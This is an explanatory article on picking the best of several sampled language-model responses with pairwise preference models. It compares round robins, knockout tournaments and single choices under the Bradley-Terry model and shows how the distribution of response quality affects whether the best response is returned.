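# Choosing the best of several sampled responses with pairwise preference models: when the best one is returned

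## How a preference model picks one response out of many

A language model generates text by random sampling, one word or piece of a word at a time, so the same prompt can produce a different response on every run. Developers use this variation by sampling several responses to one prompt and keeping one. This requires no further training of the language model, but it takes computing time to generate the responses that are discarded. A second model usually chooses which response to keep. It is called a preference model because it is trained on judgements, by people or by other models, about which of two responses is better.

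Whether the user receives the best response in the batch depends on how noisy the comparisons are and how much better that response is than the next best ones. If the top responses are almost equal in quality, even a good preference model will often return the wrong one, though the user may lose very little.

Suppose a user asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, and a program samples 64 responses and returns one. The program should return the response with the highest true quality, but nobody observes true quality directly. The program can instead observe the outcomes of comparisons between responses, or a proxy score, which is a learned model's numerical estimate of a response's quality.

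### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual model of noisy comparisons gives each response i a positive strength V_i and sets

P(i beats j) = V_i / (V_i + V_j).

A response of strength 3 thus beats a response of strength 1 three times in four. Ernst Zermelo studied the formula in 1929, and it took its name from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it again in 1952, as Vojnovic and Yun (2016) recount in *Parameter Estimation for Generalized Thurstone Choice Models*. People who train language models mostly work with the logarithm of strength, the reward r = ln V. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, give both forms. On the reward scale the formula becomes

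P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))),

so that only the difference between the two rewards matters. The unit of that difference is the logit.

| Lead in reward (logits) | Ratio of strengths | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |

Adding the same constant to every reward or multiplying every strength by the same factor doesn't change these chances, so the zero of the reward scale is arbitrary.

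To obtain a reward model, developers collect m comparisons, each with a winner w and a loser l, and choose the reward function r that makes the observed outcomes most probable. That amounts to minimising the average negative log-likelihood:

Loss = −(1/m) Σ ln [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_w − r_l))) ].

A comparison adds 0.31 to the sum if the model gives the actual winner a lead of 1 logit, and 1.31 if it gives the loser that lead. At a lead of 5 logits, the figures are 0.007 and 5.007. When the model favors the loser, the amount added grows almost as fast as the lead.

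The data for this fit are sparse, since a response in a training set typically appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. The 130 models there shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. One comparison is too few to estimate a separate reward for each response, so developers train a neural network that computes the reward from the text and can score responses outside the training set. How much of the true reward this fit recovers is a separate question.

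### Four ways to select

The program can score each response separately and return the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n in the strict sense, as *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines it, with ties broken at random. (Other authors use the name for any selection out of n.) For the 64 letters, this takes 64 scorings. This stage has no comparison noise, so ties aside, the same scores give the same pick, and any error comes from differences between the proxy score and true quality. Only the order of the scores matters, as Sun and colleagues stress, so doubling or cubing all the scores does not change the choice.

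If the scores are exact, the best of n responses falls on average at quantile n/(n + 1) of the responses the language model could write for the prompt, which is the 98.5th percentile for 64 responses. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses this quantile as its baseline. With a proxy score, the same arithmetic applies to the proxy's own ranking, so at n = 64 the pick comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time, as Gui and colleagues point out. A reward model's average accuracy over all responses may be a poor guide to its accuracy in that top 1%.

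A round robin compares every response with every other and returns the one with the most wins. For 64 responses, this takes 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 comparisons. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that chooses among candidate translations this way and traces the method to Ramon Llull in the thirteenth century. A language model reads two candidates and picks the better one. A candidate gets 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Such judges tend to favour a candidate because of its position in the prompt, so the system runs each comparison in both orders, which would take 4,032 calls for 64 responses.

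Counting wins can select an acceptable letter even when the judge decides many comparisons arbitrarily. Suppose that 10 of the 64 letters are acceptable and 54 are not, and that the judge is right whenever it compares an acceptable letter with an unacceptable one. Each acceptable letter then has at least 54 wins, while an unacceptable letter has at most 53, because it can beat only other unacceptable letters. The letter with the most wins is therefore acceptable, however the judge decides the remaining comparisons. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves this for any such split in a short lemma. Under Bradley-Terry noise, no comparison is certain. Chetrite, Diel and Lerasle (2015) proved in *The number of potential winners in Bradley-Terry model in random environment* that whether the strongest response wins a large round robin then depends on how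 strength is distributed.

A knockout needs far fewer comparisons. It pairs off the responses, drops the loser of each comparison and repeats until one response is left. With 64 responses, this takes 63 comparisons over six rounds. The best response has to win all six of its comparisons, so a single wrong result eliminates it. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, acknowledge this risk but found it small in their experiments, which used eight candidates per problem. Redrawing the bracket five times changed the results little. They attribute this to most problems having several correct candidates, so losing one early did no harm. The finding is reassuring for mathematics problems with an answer key, but less so for tasks where one response is plainly better than the rest.

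A knockout among 64 responses can repeat each comparison 32 times and still use no more comparisons than one round robin. Going by the majority of the repeated judgements can make the result more reliable, provided that they do not all share the same error. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) offers both formats, the round robin for rating all the responses and the knockout for finding one good response, and adds majority voting over repeated judgements to either.

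Finally, a judge can look at all 64 responses together and pick one. The standard idealisation is *Luce's choice model*, named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, in which response i is chosen with probability V_i divided by the sum of all 64 strengths. Vojnovic and Yun show that the same rule results if each response has a momentary performance, equal to its reward plus a random error from a bell-like distribution (the double-exponential, or Gumbel), and the judge picks the response with the largest performance. With only two responses, the rule reduces to Bradley-Terry. If the 64 rewards are spread evenly over a range of 4 logits, one such choice returns the best response about 6% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random draw.

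The closest practical counterpart is generative selection. *GenSelect* (2025) has a reasoning model compare summaries of the candidate solutions and choose among them, and *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train small models for the same task. These models are not guaranteed to follow Luce's rule.

### Two tests of success

In that example, Luce's rule returns the best of the 64 responses 6% of the time. The response it returns has an average reward of about 3 logits above the bottom of the range, compared with 2 for a random draw and 3.9 for the best of the 64. One noisy choice therefore achieves a little over half of the possible gain.

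A selector can be judged by its probability of returning the best response or by how much quality is lost when it returns a different one. The choice of test matters because the loss can be small even when the probability is low. Landesberg (2026) reports both in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using top-1 accuracy for the first and recovery for the second. Recovery is the selector's average gain over a random pick, divided by the gain a perfect selector would achieve.

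In one example, four responses have quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that cannot tell them apart picks at random and gets 0.74 on average, a serious loss compared with 0.90. If the second response had quality 0.899 instead, picking it over the best one would lose only 0.001, but top-1 accuracy would still count that choice as a failure.

Landesberg's data come from 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four responses each, and a reference label for each response stands in for its true quality. A GPT-5 judge that scored each response separately from 0 to 100 picked the top response for 31.6% of prompts (chance is 25%) and recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. Coarse scoring was part of the problem, since about two thirds of the pairs received identical scores. On 7,000 pairs, asking directly which response was better cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%.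 Those pairs included 500 easy ones that inflate the recovery figures, and choosing between two responses is easier than choosing among four. Landesberg warns that the advantage of direct comparison did not carry over to every best-of-4 test.

"Good enough" also has a formal definition. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), on learning from repeated noisy comparisons, describes algorithms that must return, with high probability, an item that no other item beats more than 50% + ε of the time. If ε is 5 percentage points, the returned response's reward can be at most 0.2 logits below the best under Bradley-Terry. If 64 rewards are spread evenly over 4 logits, any of the top four responses would qualify.

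### The gap between the best and the second best

How hard the stricter test is depends on the upper tail of the quality distribution. A bounded distribution has a maximum. A light-tailed distribution has no maximum, but the share of responses above a quality threshold t falls at least exponentially as t rises, so each fixed increase in t cuts the share by at least some fixed factor. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the share falls more slowly than any exponential. Gui and colleagues, who study the tails of scoring errors, distinguish the two types by plotting the logarithm of the share above t against t. At large t, the curve keeps sloping downward for Gaussian and Laplace distributions, but flattens towards level for the lognormal distribution, Student's t distribution and the Pareto distribution, whose share above t falls like a power of t.

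Any claim about tails has to say whether it refers to rewards or strengths, because the two can differ. If rewards r are exponentially distributed, which is light-tailed, the strengths V = exp(r) follow a Pareto distribution, which is heavy-tailed. Likewise, Gaussian rewards give lognormal strengths. Everything below is on the reward scale, because the difference between two responses' rewards, in logits, directly determines the probability that one beats the other.

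In *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms*, Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2016) needed the gap between the top two draws because the amount a firm can charge above cost depends on how far a buyer's favourite product exceeds the next best. For large n, the average gap is proportional, and often equal, to 1 / (n f(q)), where q is the level that one draw in n exceeds and f(q) is the density there. Near q there are about n f(q) responses per logit, so neighbouring responses are about 1 / (n f(q)) apart.

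For uniform rewards, the gap between neighbouring rewards, as a share of the range, follows a Beta(1, n) distribution, a known result collected in *On the sum of ordered spacings* (2020). The average gap between the best response and the runner-up is therefore exactly 1/(n + 1) of the range for any n. For Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ, the average gap is about σ / √(2 ln n), which shrinks very slowly as n grows. For exponential rewards, the average gap is the same for 10 responses as for 10,000, because the excess of the best over the runner-up follows the original exponential distribution whatever the runner-up's reward. The gaps narrow further down the ranking. Under the limiting law in *Exact record and order statistics of random walks via first-passage ideas* (2013), the gap between second and third averages half the top gap, and the next averages a third of it. For Pareto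 rewards, the top gap grows with n.

All four distributions in the table below have a standard deviation of 1.15 logits, the same as a uniform distribution 4 logits wide, so that the comparison is fair.

| Distribution of rewards | Average top-two gap | n = 64 | n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | range / (n + 1) | 0.06 logits | 0.001 logits |
| Gaussian | about σ / √(2 ln n) | 0.40 logits | 0.28 logits |
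| Exponential | σ, at any n | 1.15 logits | 1.15 logits |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | grows like n^(1/3) | 2.4 logits | 9.6 logits |

The Gaussian formula is an approximation for large n, and at 64 the true average is about a tenth higher.

In the uniform case, the best of the 64 letters leads the runner-up by 4/65, or about 0.06 logits, so a Bradley-Terry judge picks it in 51.5% of comparisons, hardly better than a coin toss. A lead of 0.40 logits, the Gaussian figure, wins about 60%, and a lead of 1.15 logits wins 76%. For these wider gaps the percentages are somewhat too high, because the gap varies from batch to batch and a very large lead raises the win rate less than a very small one lowers it. With exponential rewards of mean 1 logit, for instance, the best beats the runner-up in 69% of comparisons on average (exactly ln 2), whereas a fixed lead of 1 logit would win 73%.

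The two tests give different results here. In the uniform case, returning the runner-up loses 0.06 logits, a difference no reader of the letter would notice. In the exponential case, the best response is easier to identify, but failing to return it loses more than one logit on average.

More comparisons are of limited help when the top two responses have similar rewards. In a round robin among the 64 letters with uniform rewards, the best letter wins about 83% of its 63 comparisons. Its expected total is only about half a win above the runner-up's, while the standard deviation of each total is nearly three wins.

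## Comparing every response with every other

In a round robin, a larger batch gives every response more opponents, which makes the totals more informative, but it also adds responses nearly as good as the best one. Which effect is stronger depends on how crowded the upper end of the quality distribution is.

Chetrite and colleagues answered this question for large batches. In their model, n players receive strengths independently from one distribution, and every pair meets once. Each match follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and the player with the most wins is the champion. They call this a Bradley-Terry model in a random environment, where the environment is the set of randomly drawn strengths. The idea came from an earlier study of baseball, which modelled the strengths of American teams as uniform draws from an interval. Le Corff, Lerasle and Vernet (2018) report in *A Bayesian nonparametric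 approach for generalized Bradley-Terry models in random environment* that the study predicted the teams' winning and losing streaks very well. The assumption of independently drawn strengths suits language models better than baseball, because responses sampled separately from one prompt with the same settings are independent draws from one distribution.

### Counting wins and fitting the model

Counting wins may seem to waste information, since a win over a strong response counts no more than a win over a weak one. In a full round robin, though, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results gives the same ranking. The strengths that make the observed results most probable satisfy, for every response i,

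number of wins of i = Σ_{j ≠ i} V_i / (V_i + V_j).

The fitted model therefore reproduces each response's actual number of wins. Each response is compared with all the others, so the sum on the right is larger for a stronger response, and a response with more wins must have a higher fitted strength. Maximum likelihood thus ranks the responses by number of wins, a result for which Chetrite and colleagues cite a 1957 paper by Ford.

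Le Corff and colleagues note that the maximum likelihood strengths exist only if a chain of wins leads from each response to every other. An unbeaten response breaks that condition, so its fitted strength grows without limit, but counting wins still puts it first. Fitting strengths and counting wins can rank responses differently when some pairs are never compared, because the responses then face opponents of different strength.

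### When the strongest player wins

Theorem 1 of Chetrite and colleagues gives two conditions under which the probability that the strongest player becomes champion tends to 1 as n grows. The first is that the average of V², where V is a player's strength, is finite. The second is that, for some exponent p below 1/2, the function S(x)^p is convex near the top of the strength range, where S(x) is the share of players stronger than x. This means that the graph of S(x)^p flattens as it falls to zero.

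Standard unbounded distributions with a finite second moment meet the second condition. For example, if strength is exponentially distributed, S(x) is exp(−x), and every positive power of that function is convex. Lognormal strengths, which correspond to Gaussian rewards, also meet it.

If strength has a maximum, whether S^p is convex depends on the endpoint exponent α. At a distance u below the maximum, S is proportional to u^α, so S^p is proportional to u^(αp). This is convex only if αp is at least 1, which requires α above 2 when p is below 1/2. Near-best players must therefore be rare. Uniform strengths have α = 1 and fail the condition. A density that falls linearly to zero has α = 2, the borderline case. Rewards and strengths have the same exponent because, near a finite maximum, small differences in one are proportional to small differences in the other.

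Theorem 2 covers bounded strengths with α below 2, where the number of potential winners grows roughly like n^(1 − α/2). When n is large, the champion is almost certainly outside the top n^γ players if γ is smaller than 1 − α/2, and almost certainly among them if γ is larger. The strongest player is always in the top n^γ, including when γ is smaller than 1 − α/2, so its chance of becoming champion tends to zero.

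A short calculation explains the exponent. Consider a response whose strength is a small distance u below the maximum.

1. In each comparison, its chance of winning is lower than the best response's by an amount proportional to u. Over the whole round robin it therefore falls behind by about n × u wins, up to a constant factor.
2. The luck in n comparisons has a standard deviation proportional to √n.
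3. The response has a realistic chance of overtaking the best only if n × u is no larger than about √n, which means that u is no larger than about 1/√n.
4. The share of responses that close to the maximum is about (1/√n)^α, or n^(−α/2). Multiplying by n gives n^(1 − α/2) potential winners.

With 64 responses of uniformly distributed quality, there are 64^(1/2), or about 8, potential winners. If α is above 2, the exponent is negative, so on average fewer than one response lies within 1/√n of the maximum, and the best response's lead is usually too large for chance to reverse.

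| Endpoint exponent α | Share of responses within a tenth of the range of the maximum | Potential winners, n = 64 | Potential winners, n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 23 | 512 |
| 1 (uniform) | 10% | 8 | 64 |
| 1.5 | 3% | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.1% | the best only, in the limit | the best only, in the limit |

The second column assumes that the power law holds over the whole range, and the last two leave out constant factors. In the extreme case α = 0, a fixed share of the responses is exactly at the maximum, as when many sampled solutions to a mathematics problem are correct. The number of potential winners is then proportional to n, but they are all tied for best.

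Theorem 3 concerns one extra player who joins a bounded field with α below 2. How far above the others must this player stand to become champion? Scale the strengths so that the field's maximum is 1, and let θ be the average of V / (1 + V)² over the field. The threshold is a strength of 1 + ε, where

ε = √[ (2 − α) ln n / (θ n) ].

The player's chance of becoming champion tends to 1 if its margin over the field's maximum stays above this threshold by some fixed proportion, and to 0 if the margin stays below the threshold by a fixed proportion.

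The formula comes from balancing lead against luck, as before. The extra player's expected lead over someone at the ceiling is about n θ ε wins, and the standard deviation of each total is about √(n θ). The player has to beat the luckiest of roughly n^(1 − α/2) rivals. The largest of M independent Gaussian errors is about √(2 ln M) standard deviations, which here is √((2 − α) ln n). Setting the expected lead equal to that many standard deviations gives ε.

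For uniform strengths, θ is ln 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19, and with 4,096 players the threshold is a strength about 10% above the ceiling. A player with that lead, 0.1 logits, wins about 52% of direct comparisons with a player at the ceiling. A round robin among thousands of responses can therefore identify a standout that a single comparison would barely distinguish from its closest rival. With 64 players the formula puts the threshold 58% above the ceiling, which is too large for the underlying approximation to be accurate, but it suggests that a standout in a batch of that size needs a lead of around half a logit or more.

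### How much quality is lost

When quality is bounded and α is below 2, a returned response that isn't the best is still nearly as strong. A response can win only if its strength is within about 1/√n of the maximum, so the loss in strength is also about 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent α affects how many responses are that close to the maximum, but not how close a response must be to win. The proof by Chetrite and colleagues implies this bound, since it shows that the winner is within n^(−1/2 + δ) of the maximum for any small positive δ. For α above 2, the probability that the best response wins tends to 1. When it doesn't win, the loss is limited for the same reason, since the winner needs enough luck in its comparisons to overcome the best response's lead in strength.

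For the 64 letters with rewards spread evenly over 4 logits, the best letter wins the round robin about 25% of the time if luck in the totals is roughly Gaussian. The winner is on average about 0.17 logits worse than the best letter, which puts its average reward about 3.8 logits above the bottom of the range. The round robin therefore achieves about 90% of the possible gain. A single choice by Luce's rule achieves a little over half of the possible gain, but needs only one judgement instead of 2,016.

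With 4,096 letters over the same range, the best letter's chance of winning falls to about 5%, but the average loss also falls, to about 0.02 logits. Someone who measured only top-1 accuracy would conclude that the larger batch had made selection worse, even though the user would get a slightly better letter.

### Repeating each comparison

A developer who needs the very best response can run the whole round robin K times and add up the wins. The same rough calculation shows how far this helps, though it is a heuristic and not a published theorem about the Bradley-Terry model. The expected deficit of a response at distance u grows to K × n × u wins, while the luck grows only to √(K × n). The response can now overtake the best only if u is below about 1/√(K n), which leaves about

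n^(1 − α/2) / K^(α/2)

potential winners. This number falls to one when K is about n^(2/α − 1).

For uniform quality, K must therefore be of order n. Four repetitions would reduce the 8 potential winners among 64 responses to about 4, while reducing them to one would take about 64 repetitions, or 129,024 comparisons. If α is 1.5, about 4 repetitions are enough. If α is 0.5, the formula gives about 262,000 repetitions of the full round robin, which is impractical. But in that case many other responses are almost as good as the best one, so there is little reason to insist on finding it.

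The calculation also assumes that each verdict is drawn independently at random, so it does not apply to a judge model that always gives the same verdict on the same two letters.

Ben-Naim and Hengartner, in *How to Choose a Champion*, found the same cubic growth in the number of games for a simpler league, where the weaker team wins any match with a fixed probability, however large the difference in strength. A team's average chance of winning then falls linearly with its rank, as it does near the top under Bradley-Terry when quality is uniformly distributed. If each of N teams plays t games, the champion's typical rank is about N/√t. When every pair meets once or twice in a season, t is of order N, so the champion typically ranks around √N. For the best team to win reliably, each team must play about N² games, which makes about N³ in the whole league.

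Ben-Naim and Hengartner describe their analysis as heuristic and tested it by simulation with q = 1/4. In leagues of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 teams, the champion's average rank fell with the number of games as predicted. With N³ games, the best team became champion only about 70% of the time. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012), a later paper on the same model, acknowledges that the fixed upset probability is a very significant assumption. Agreement between the two models supports the exponent for α = 1 but does not test the formula for other values of α.

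Most of the comparisons in a repeated round robin involve responses with no chance of winning. Ben-Naim and Hengartner therefore proposed a preliminary round in which each team plays about N^(4/5) games and only the top N^(3/5) teams go on to a long final league. This reduces the total from about N³ games to about N^(9/5). Ignoring constant factors, each of 64 responses would take part in about 28 preliminary comparisons, and about 12 would advance. In simulations with 10, 100 and 1,000 teams, the best team again won 70% of the time, and the champion was one of the three best teams 98% of the time. Even with 10 teams, the preliminary round cut the number of games by a factor of more than 10.

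### Strengths with heavier tails

The second-moment condition in Theorem 1 excludes some plausible reward distributions. Exponential rewards with a mean of m logits give Pareto strengths with tail index a = 1/m. The average of V² is finite only if a is above 2, so the theorem covers exponential rewards only when their mean is below half a logit. It does not cover the exponential rewards compared earlier, which have a mean of 1.15 logits and a tail index of 0.87. Chetrite and colleagues expect that the condition can be weakened, but the abstract of the final version of their paper, published in 2017, still refers to a moment condition.

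A rough calculation suggests that the real boundary is at a tail index of 1. Among n Pareto strengths with tail index a, the largest is of order n^(1/a). The strongest response, with strength V_1, loses to opponent j, with strength V_j, with probability roughly V_j / V_1. Its expected number of losses is therefore about the sum of the other strengths divided by V_1.

Suppose first that a lies between 1 and 2. Average strength is then finite, so total strength is proportional to n, and the strongest response loses about n^(1 − 1/a) comparisons. The ratio of its strength to the runner-up's does not shrink towards 1 as n grows, so the runner-up's expected losses are higher by an amount that is also of order n^(1 − 1/a). Random variation in either response's losses is only of order the square root of that, so the strongest response should still win in the limit, though convergence is slow. For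 a = 1.5, ignoring constants, its lead is about 4 wins with random variation of 2 at n = 64, and 16 wins with random variation of 4 at n = 4,096.

When a is below 1, a few top responses hold most of the total strength. The sum is a small multiple of V_1, so the top responses lose only a few comparisons each, however large the batch. For example, exponential rewards with a mean of 2 logits give a = 1/2. In a large batch, the best response then loses about 0.8 comparisons on average and the runner-up about 2.4. Neither number grows with n, so more responses do not make the result more certain. The runner-up also wins its direct comparison with the best about 21% of the time. Its probability of becoming champion therefore does not vanish as n grows.

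In this example, the best response leads the runner-up by 2 logits on average, but by only about 0.8 logits in batches where the runner-up wins their direct comparison, because the runner-up wins mainly when the gap is small. A loss of 0.8 logits is still noticeable, and unlike the loss for bounded quality, it does not shrink as the batch grows.

Still heavier tails make the problem easy again. With Pareto rewards, strength has a heavier tail than any power law, and the gap between the top two responses grows with n. The best response should therefore win all its comparisons once n is large enough.

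| Rewards | Strengths | Does the best response win a very large round robin? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, α below 2 | Bounded | Almost never | Proved by Chetrite and colleagues |
| Bounded, α above 2 | Bounded | Almost always | Proved by Chetrite and colleagues |
| Gaussian | Lognormal | Almost always | Proved by Chetrite and colleagues |
| Exponential, mean below 0.5 logits | Pareto, a above 2 | Almost always | Proved by Chetrite and colleagues |
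| Exponential, mean between 0.5 and 1 logit | Pareto, a between 1 and 2 | Almost always | Rough calculation |
| Exponential, mean above 1 logit | Pareto, a below 1 | Often, but the runner-up keeps a real chance | Rough calculation |
| Pareto | Heavier than any power law | Almost always | Rough calculation |

Tournament simulations with a different noise model also give irregular results. In *Three Prominent Tournament Formats*, Ryvkin and Ortmann (2006) drew each player's ability from a uniform, normal or Pareto distribution and added Gaussian noise to it in every match. Ability here corresponds to reward in the Bradley-Terry model. *The efficacy of tournament designs* (2021), a later survey, reports that when abilities have a fat tail, the chance that the best player wins a round robin both rises and falls as the number of players grows. A likely reason is that extra players first add competition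 and only later widen the gap between the top players.

Ryvkin and Ortmann assume that an organiser gains nothing unless the best player wins. They call this a serious restriction but defend it for cases where one player is far better than the rest, which a long-tailed distribution such as the Pareto tends to produce. The same reasoning supports using top-1 accuracy to judge selection among sampled responses only when one response is likely to be far better than the others.

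### Batches of 8 to 64 responses

The theorems describe what happens as n grows without limit. They don't establish how large n must be for the limit to be a good approximation, and batches of 8 to 64 responses can behave quite differently.

By Theorem 1, the best response wins in the limit of many responses when rewards are Gaussian, but this limit is a poor guide for a developer with 64 responses. With a reward standard deviation of 1.15 logits and 64 responses, the best response's expected lead over the runner-up is about 2.5 wins, while the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of about 3.4. After accounting for how the gap varies from batch to batch, the runner-up finishes ahead nearly 30% of the time. With 4,096 responses, the expected lead is about 35 wins and the standard deviation is 15, but the runner-up still finishes ahead in roughly one batch in seven.

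The figure of 8 potential winners for uniform quality comes from the exponent alone, but constant factors matter as well. If rewards are uniform over 4 logits, α is 1 and about 6 of 64 responses have expected totals within one standard deviation of the best possible. If strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, α is still 1, but the number is about 18 because many more responses are close to the top in logits. For a batch of 8, the exponent gives about 3 potential winners, an estimate too rough to distinguish 2 from 5.

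Ties for first place are also common in small batches. Among four equally strong responses, two or more share the top score exactly half the time. In *On Round-Robin Tournaments with a Unique Maximum Score*, Malinovsky and Moon (2022) proved that the probability of such a tie tends to zero as the number of equally strong players grows, a claim that Richard Epstein had published without proof in 1967. A program selecting among 8 responses, whose totals are whole numbers from 0 to 7, still needs a rule for breaking ties.

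Equally strong responses also provide a benchmark for the winner's total. Among 64 such responses, each wins 31.5 comparisons on average, but the highest total in the batch averages about 41. Luck alone can therefore produce a winner that beats 65% of its 63 opponents, so that win rate is not good evidence of quality. A developer who wants to know whether the winner is better than the rest should compare its total with 41, not with 31.5.

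Exact probabilities are hard to obtain even in this simple case. A round robin of n players has 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible sets of results (*The efficacy of tournament designs*), which is about 268 million for 8 responses and 2^2016 for 64. *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (Malinovsky, 2026) describes the exact distribution of the top scores as computationally intractable even for small n, and instead derives limits and rates of convergence for equally strong players.

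For a particular batch size, simulation is the practical alternative, but its results are only as accurate as the assumed distribution of strengths. The review *Tournament design* (2024) warns that simulation studies are mainly meant to compare formats, not to estimate accurately a player's chance of winning a particular tournament. The same caution applies to the percentages given here for the 64 letters, which assume evenly spread rewards and exact Bradley-Terry noise.

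A ranking that is reliable overall may still put the wrong response first. Teachers sometimes grade essays by comparing them in pairs, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a meta-analysis of 101 such datasets, about 10 comparisons per essay were generally enough for a reliable scale. For 64 responses, that would take about 320 comparisons instead of the 2,016 in a full round robin. But this kind of reliability measures how well the scale separates items across the whole range. In a full round robin, each response has 63 comparisons, over six times as many as the meta-analysis found sufficient, and the best of the 64 letters with uniform rewards still comes first only about a quarter of the time.

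It would help to know the distribution of response strengths for the given prompt. Le Corff and colleagues developed a method for estimating such a distribution from a small number of comparisons per player, and tried it on simulated data modelled on the 2017–18 French football league season. They build on earlier work that defined a maximum likelihood estimate of the distribution even when each player has taken part in only two contests. This is possible because estimating the distribution across the population of players does not require an accurate strength for each one.

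The guarantees do not cover every distribution in the table above. The convergence theorem of Le Corff and colleagues assumes that every possible match result has at least a fixed positive probability, whichever two responses are compared. Under Bradley-Terry this rules out unbounded rewards, since a strong enough response would beat a weak one almost every time. Even when quality is bounded, the number of potential winners depends on α, which describes only the responses closest to the maximum. In a batch of 64 with uniform quality, about six responses fall in the top tenth of the range, which is very little data for estimating α.

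## Knockout tournaments and single choices among many

A knockout and a single choice among all the responses both need far fewer judgements than a round robin. A knockout finds the best response at least as often as a single choice under Luce's rule.

### One choice among all the responses

Under Luce's rule, the chance that the judge picks the best response equals that response's share of the total strength:

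P(best) = V_max / (V_1 + V_2 + … + V_n).

If strength is bounded, the total grows in proportion to n while V_max stays below a fixed maximum, so the chance of choosing the best response falls like 1/n. For rewards spread evenly over 4 logits, it is about 6% with 64 responses and 0.1% with 4,096, roughly four times the chance with a random draw. A round robin does better when near-best responses are rare, but a single choice does not, because the many mediocre responses together hold most of the strength.

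For Gaussian rewards, whether a handful of top responses dominate the total strength depends on the standard deviation σ. If r is the reward measured from the average, the responses near r have a combined strength proportional to n × (density at r) × exp(r), which peaks at r = σ². The best of n responses lies at about σ√(2 ln n). If σ is below √(2 ln n), the peak lies below the best response, where there are many others, and these hold nearly all the strength. If σ is above √(2 ln n), the peak lies beyond the best response, so the top few dominate.

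The threshold is 2.88 logits for 64 responses and 4.08 for 4,096. It is the freezing threshold of the random energy model, a physics model that Bernard Derrida introduced around 1980. Below a critical temperature, almost all the probability in that model is on a few states of lowest energy.

With only 64 responses, the change is gradual. The judge picks the best response about 45% of the time when σ is 2.88 logits and about 13% of the time when σ is 1.15. For any fixed σ, the chance of picking the best response tends to zero as n grows, even though a round robin with the same rewards would eventually find it almost every time.

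The chance of returning the best response does not vanish as the number of responses grows if strengths follow a Pareto distribution with tail index a below 1, which corresponds to exponential rewards with a mean above 1 logit. The average ratio of the total strength to the largest strength then tends to 1/(1 − a), a result that goes back to a 1952 paper by Donald Darling.

1. Call the largest strength m. The other strengths are draws from the same distribution, restricted to values below m, and their average is about m^(1−a) × a/(1 − a).
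2. There are about n of them, so their sum divided by m is about n × m^(−a) × a/(1 − a).
3. The share of responses above m is m^(−a). For the largest of n draws, n × m^(−a) averages about 1.
4. The total is therefore on average 1 + a/(1 − a) = 1/(1 − a) times the largest strength.

The judge's chance of picking the best response is the average of the largest strength divided by the total, which is at least 1 − a. For exponential rewards with a mean of 2 logits, a is 1/2. The total is then on average twice the largest strength, and the judge picks the best response about 63% of the time in a large batch. With a mean of 1.15 logits, the chance falls slowly toward about a quarter as the batch grows.

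| Rewards, standard deviation 1.15 logits | Chance of picking the best, n = 64 | n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6% | 0.1% |
| Gaussian | 13% | 0.9% |
| Exponential | 38% | 31% |

The figures for Gaussian and exponential rewards come from approximate numerical calculation.

Sampling more responses raises the average quality of a single choice only a little. With Gaussian rewards and σ below the threshold, the chosen response averages about σ² above the mean, however large the batch. For σ = 1.15, that is at most 1.3 logits. The best of 64 responses is about 2.7 logits above the mean, and the best of 4,096 is about 4.2 above it. A single choice therefore achieves a little under half of the possible gain with 64 responses and about a third with 4,096.

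### What a knockout guarantees

*Random Knockout Tournaments* (Adler, Cao and colleagues, 2016) proves that the strongest player wins a knockout with probability at least its strength, V_max, divided by the sum of all players' strengths, which is its chance of being chosen under Luce's rule. The result assumes that match outcomes follow the Bradley-Terry model and that pairing is random in every round. It holds for any number of matches per round, including when some players sit out.

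The proof tracks each player's weight through the tournament. A remaining player's weight is its strength divided by the total strength of the players still in, and an eliminated player's weight is zero. Adler and colleagues first show that, over one round, the expected weight of the stronger of two players grows by at least as large a factor as the weaker player's. The weights always add up to 1, so they can't all shrink on average, and the strongest player's expected weight therefore never falls from one round to the next. At the end the winner has weight 1 and everyone else has weight 0, so a player's expected final weight is its chance of winning. For the strongest player, that chance is at least its starting weight.

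So every favourable result for Luce's rule also holds for a knockout. For example, if rewards are exponentially distributed with a mean of 2 logits, the best response wins a large knockout at least about 63% of the time.

Adler and colleagues also show that if every remaining player competes in each round, a player's chance of winning the tournament is at most p^s, where s is the number of rounds and p is the player's chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. This bound is loose because opponents get stronger in later rounds. The best of the 64 letters beats a random opponent about 83% of the time, so its chance of winning all six rounds is at most 33%.

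The two bounds leave a wide range, from 6% to 33%. Working through the six rounds numerically gives a chance of about 12%, twice the chance under Luce's rule and half the chance in a round robin. The winner is on average about 0.36 logits worse than the best letter. A knockout achieves about 80% of the possible gain with 63 comparisons, while the round robin needs 2,016 to achieve about 90%.

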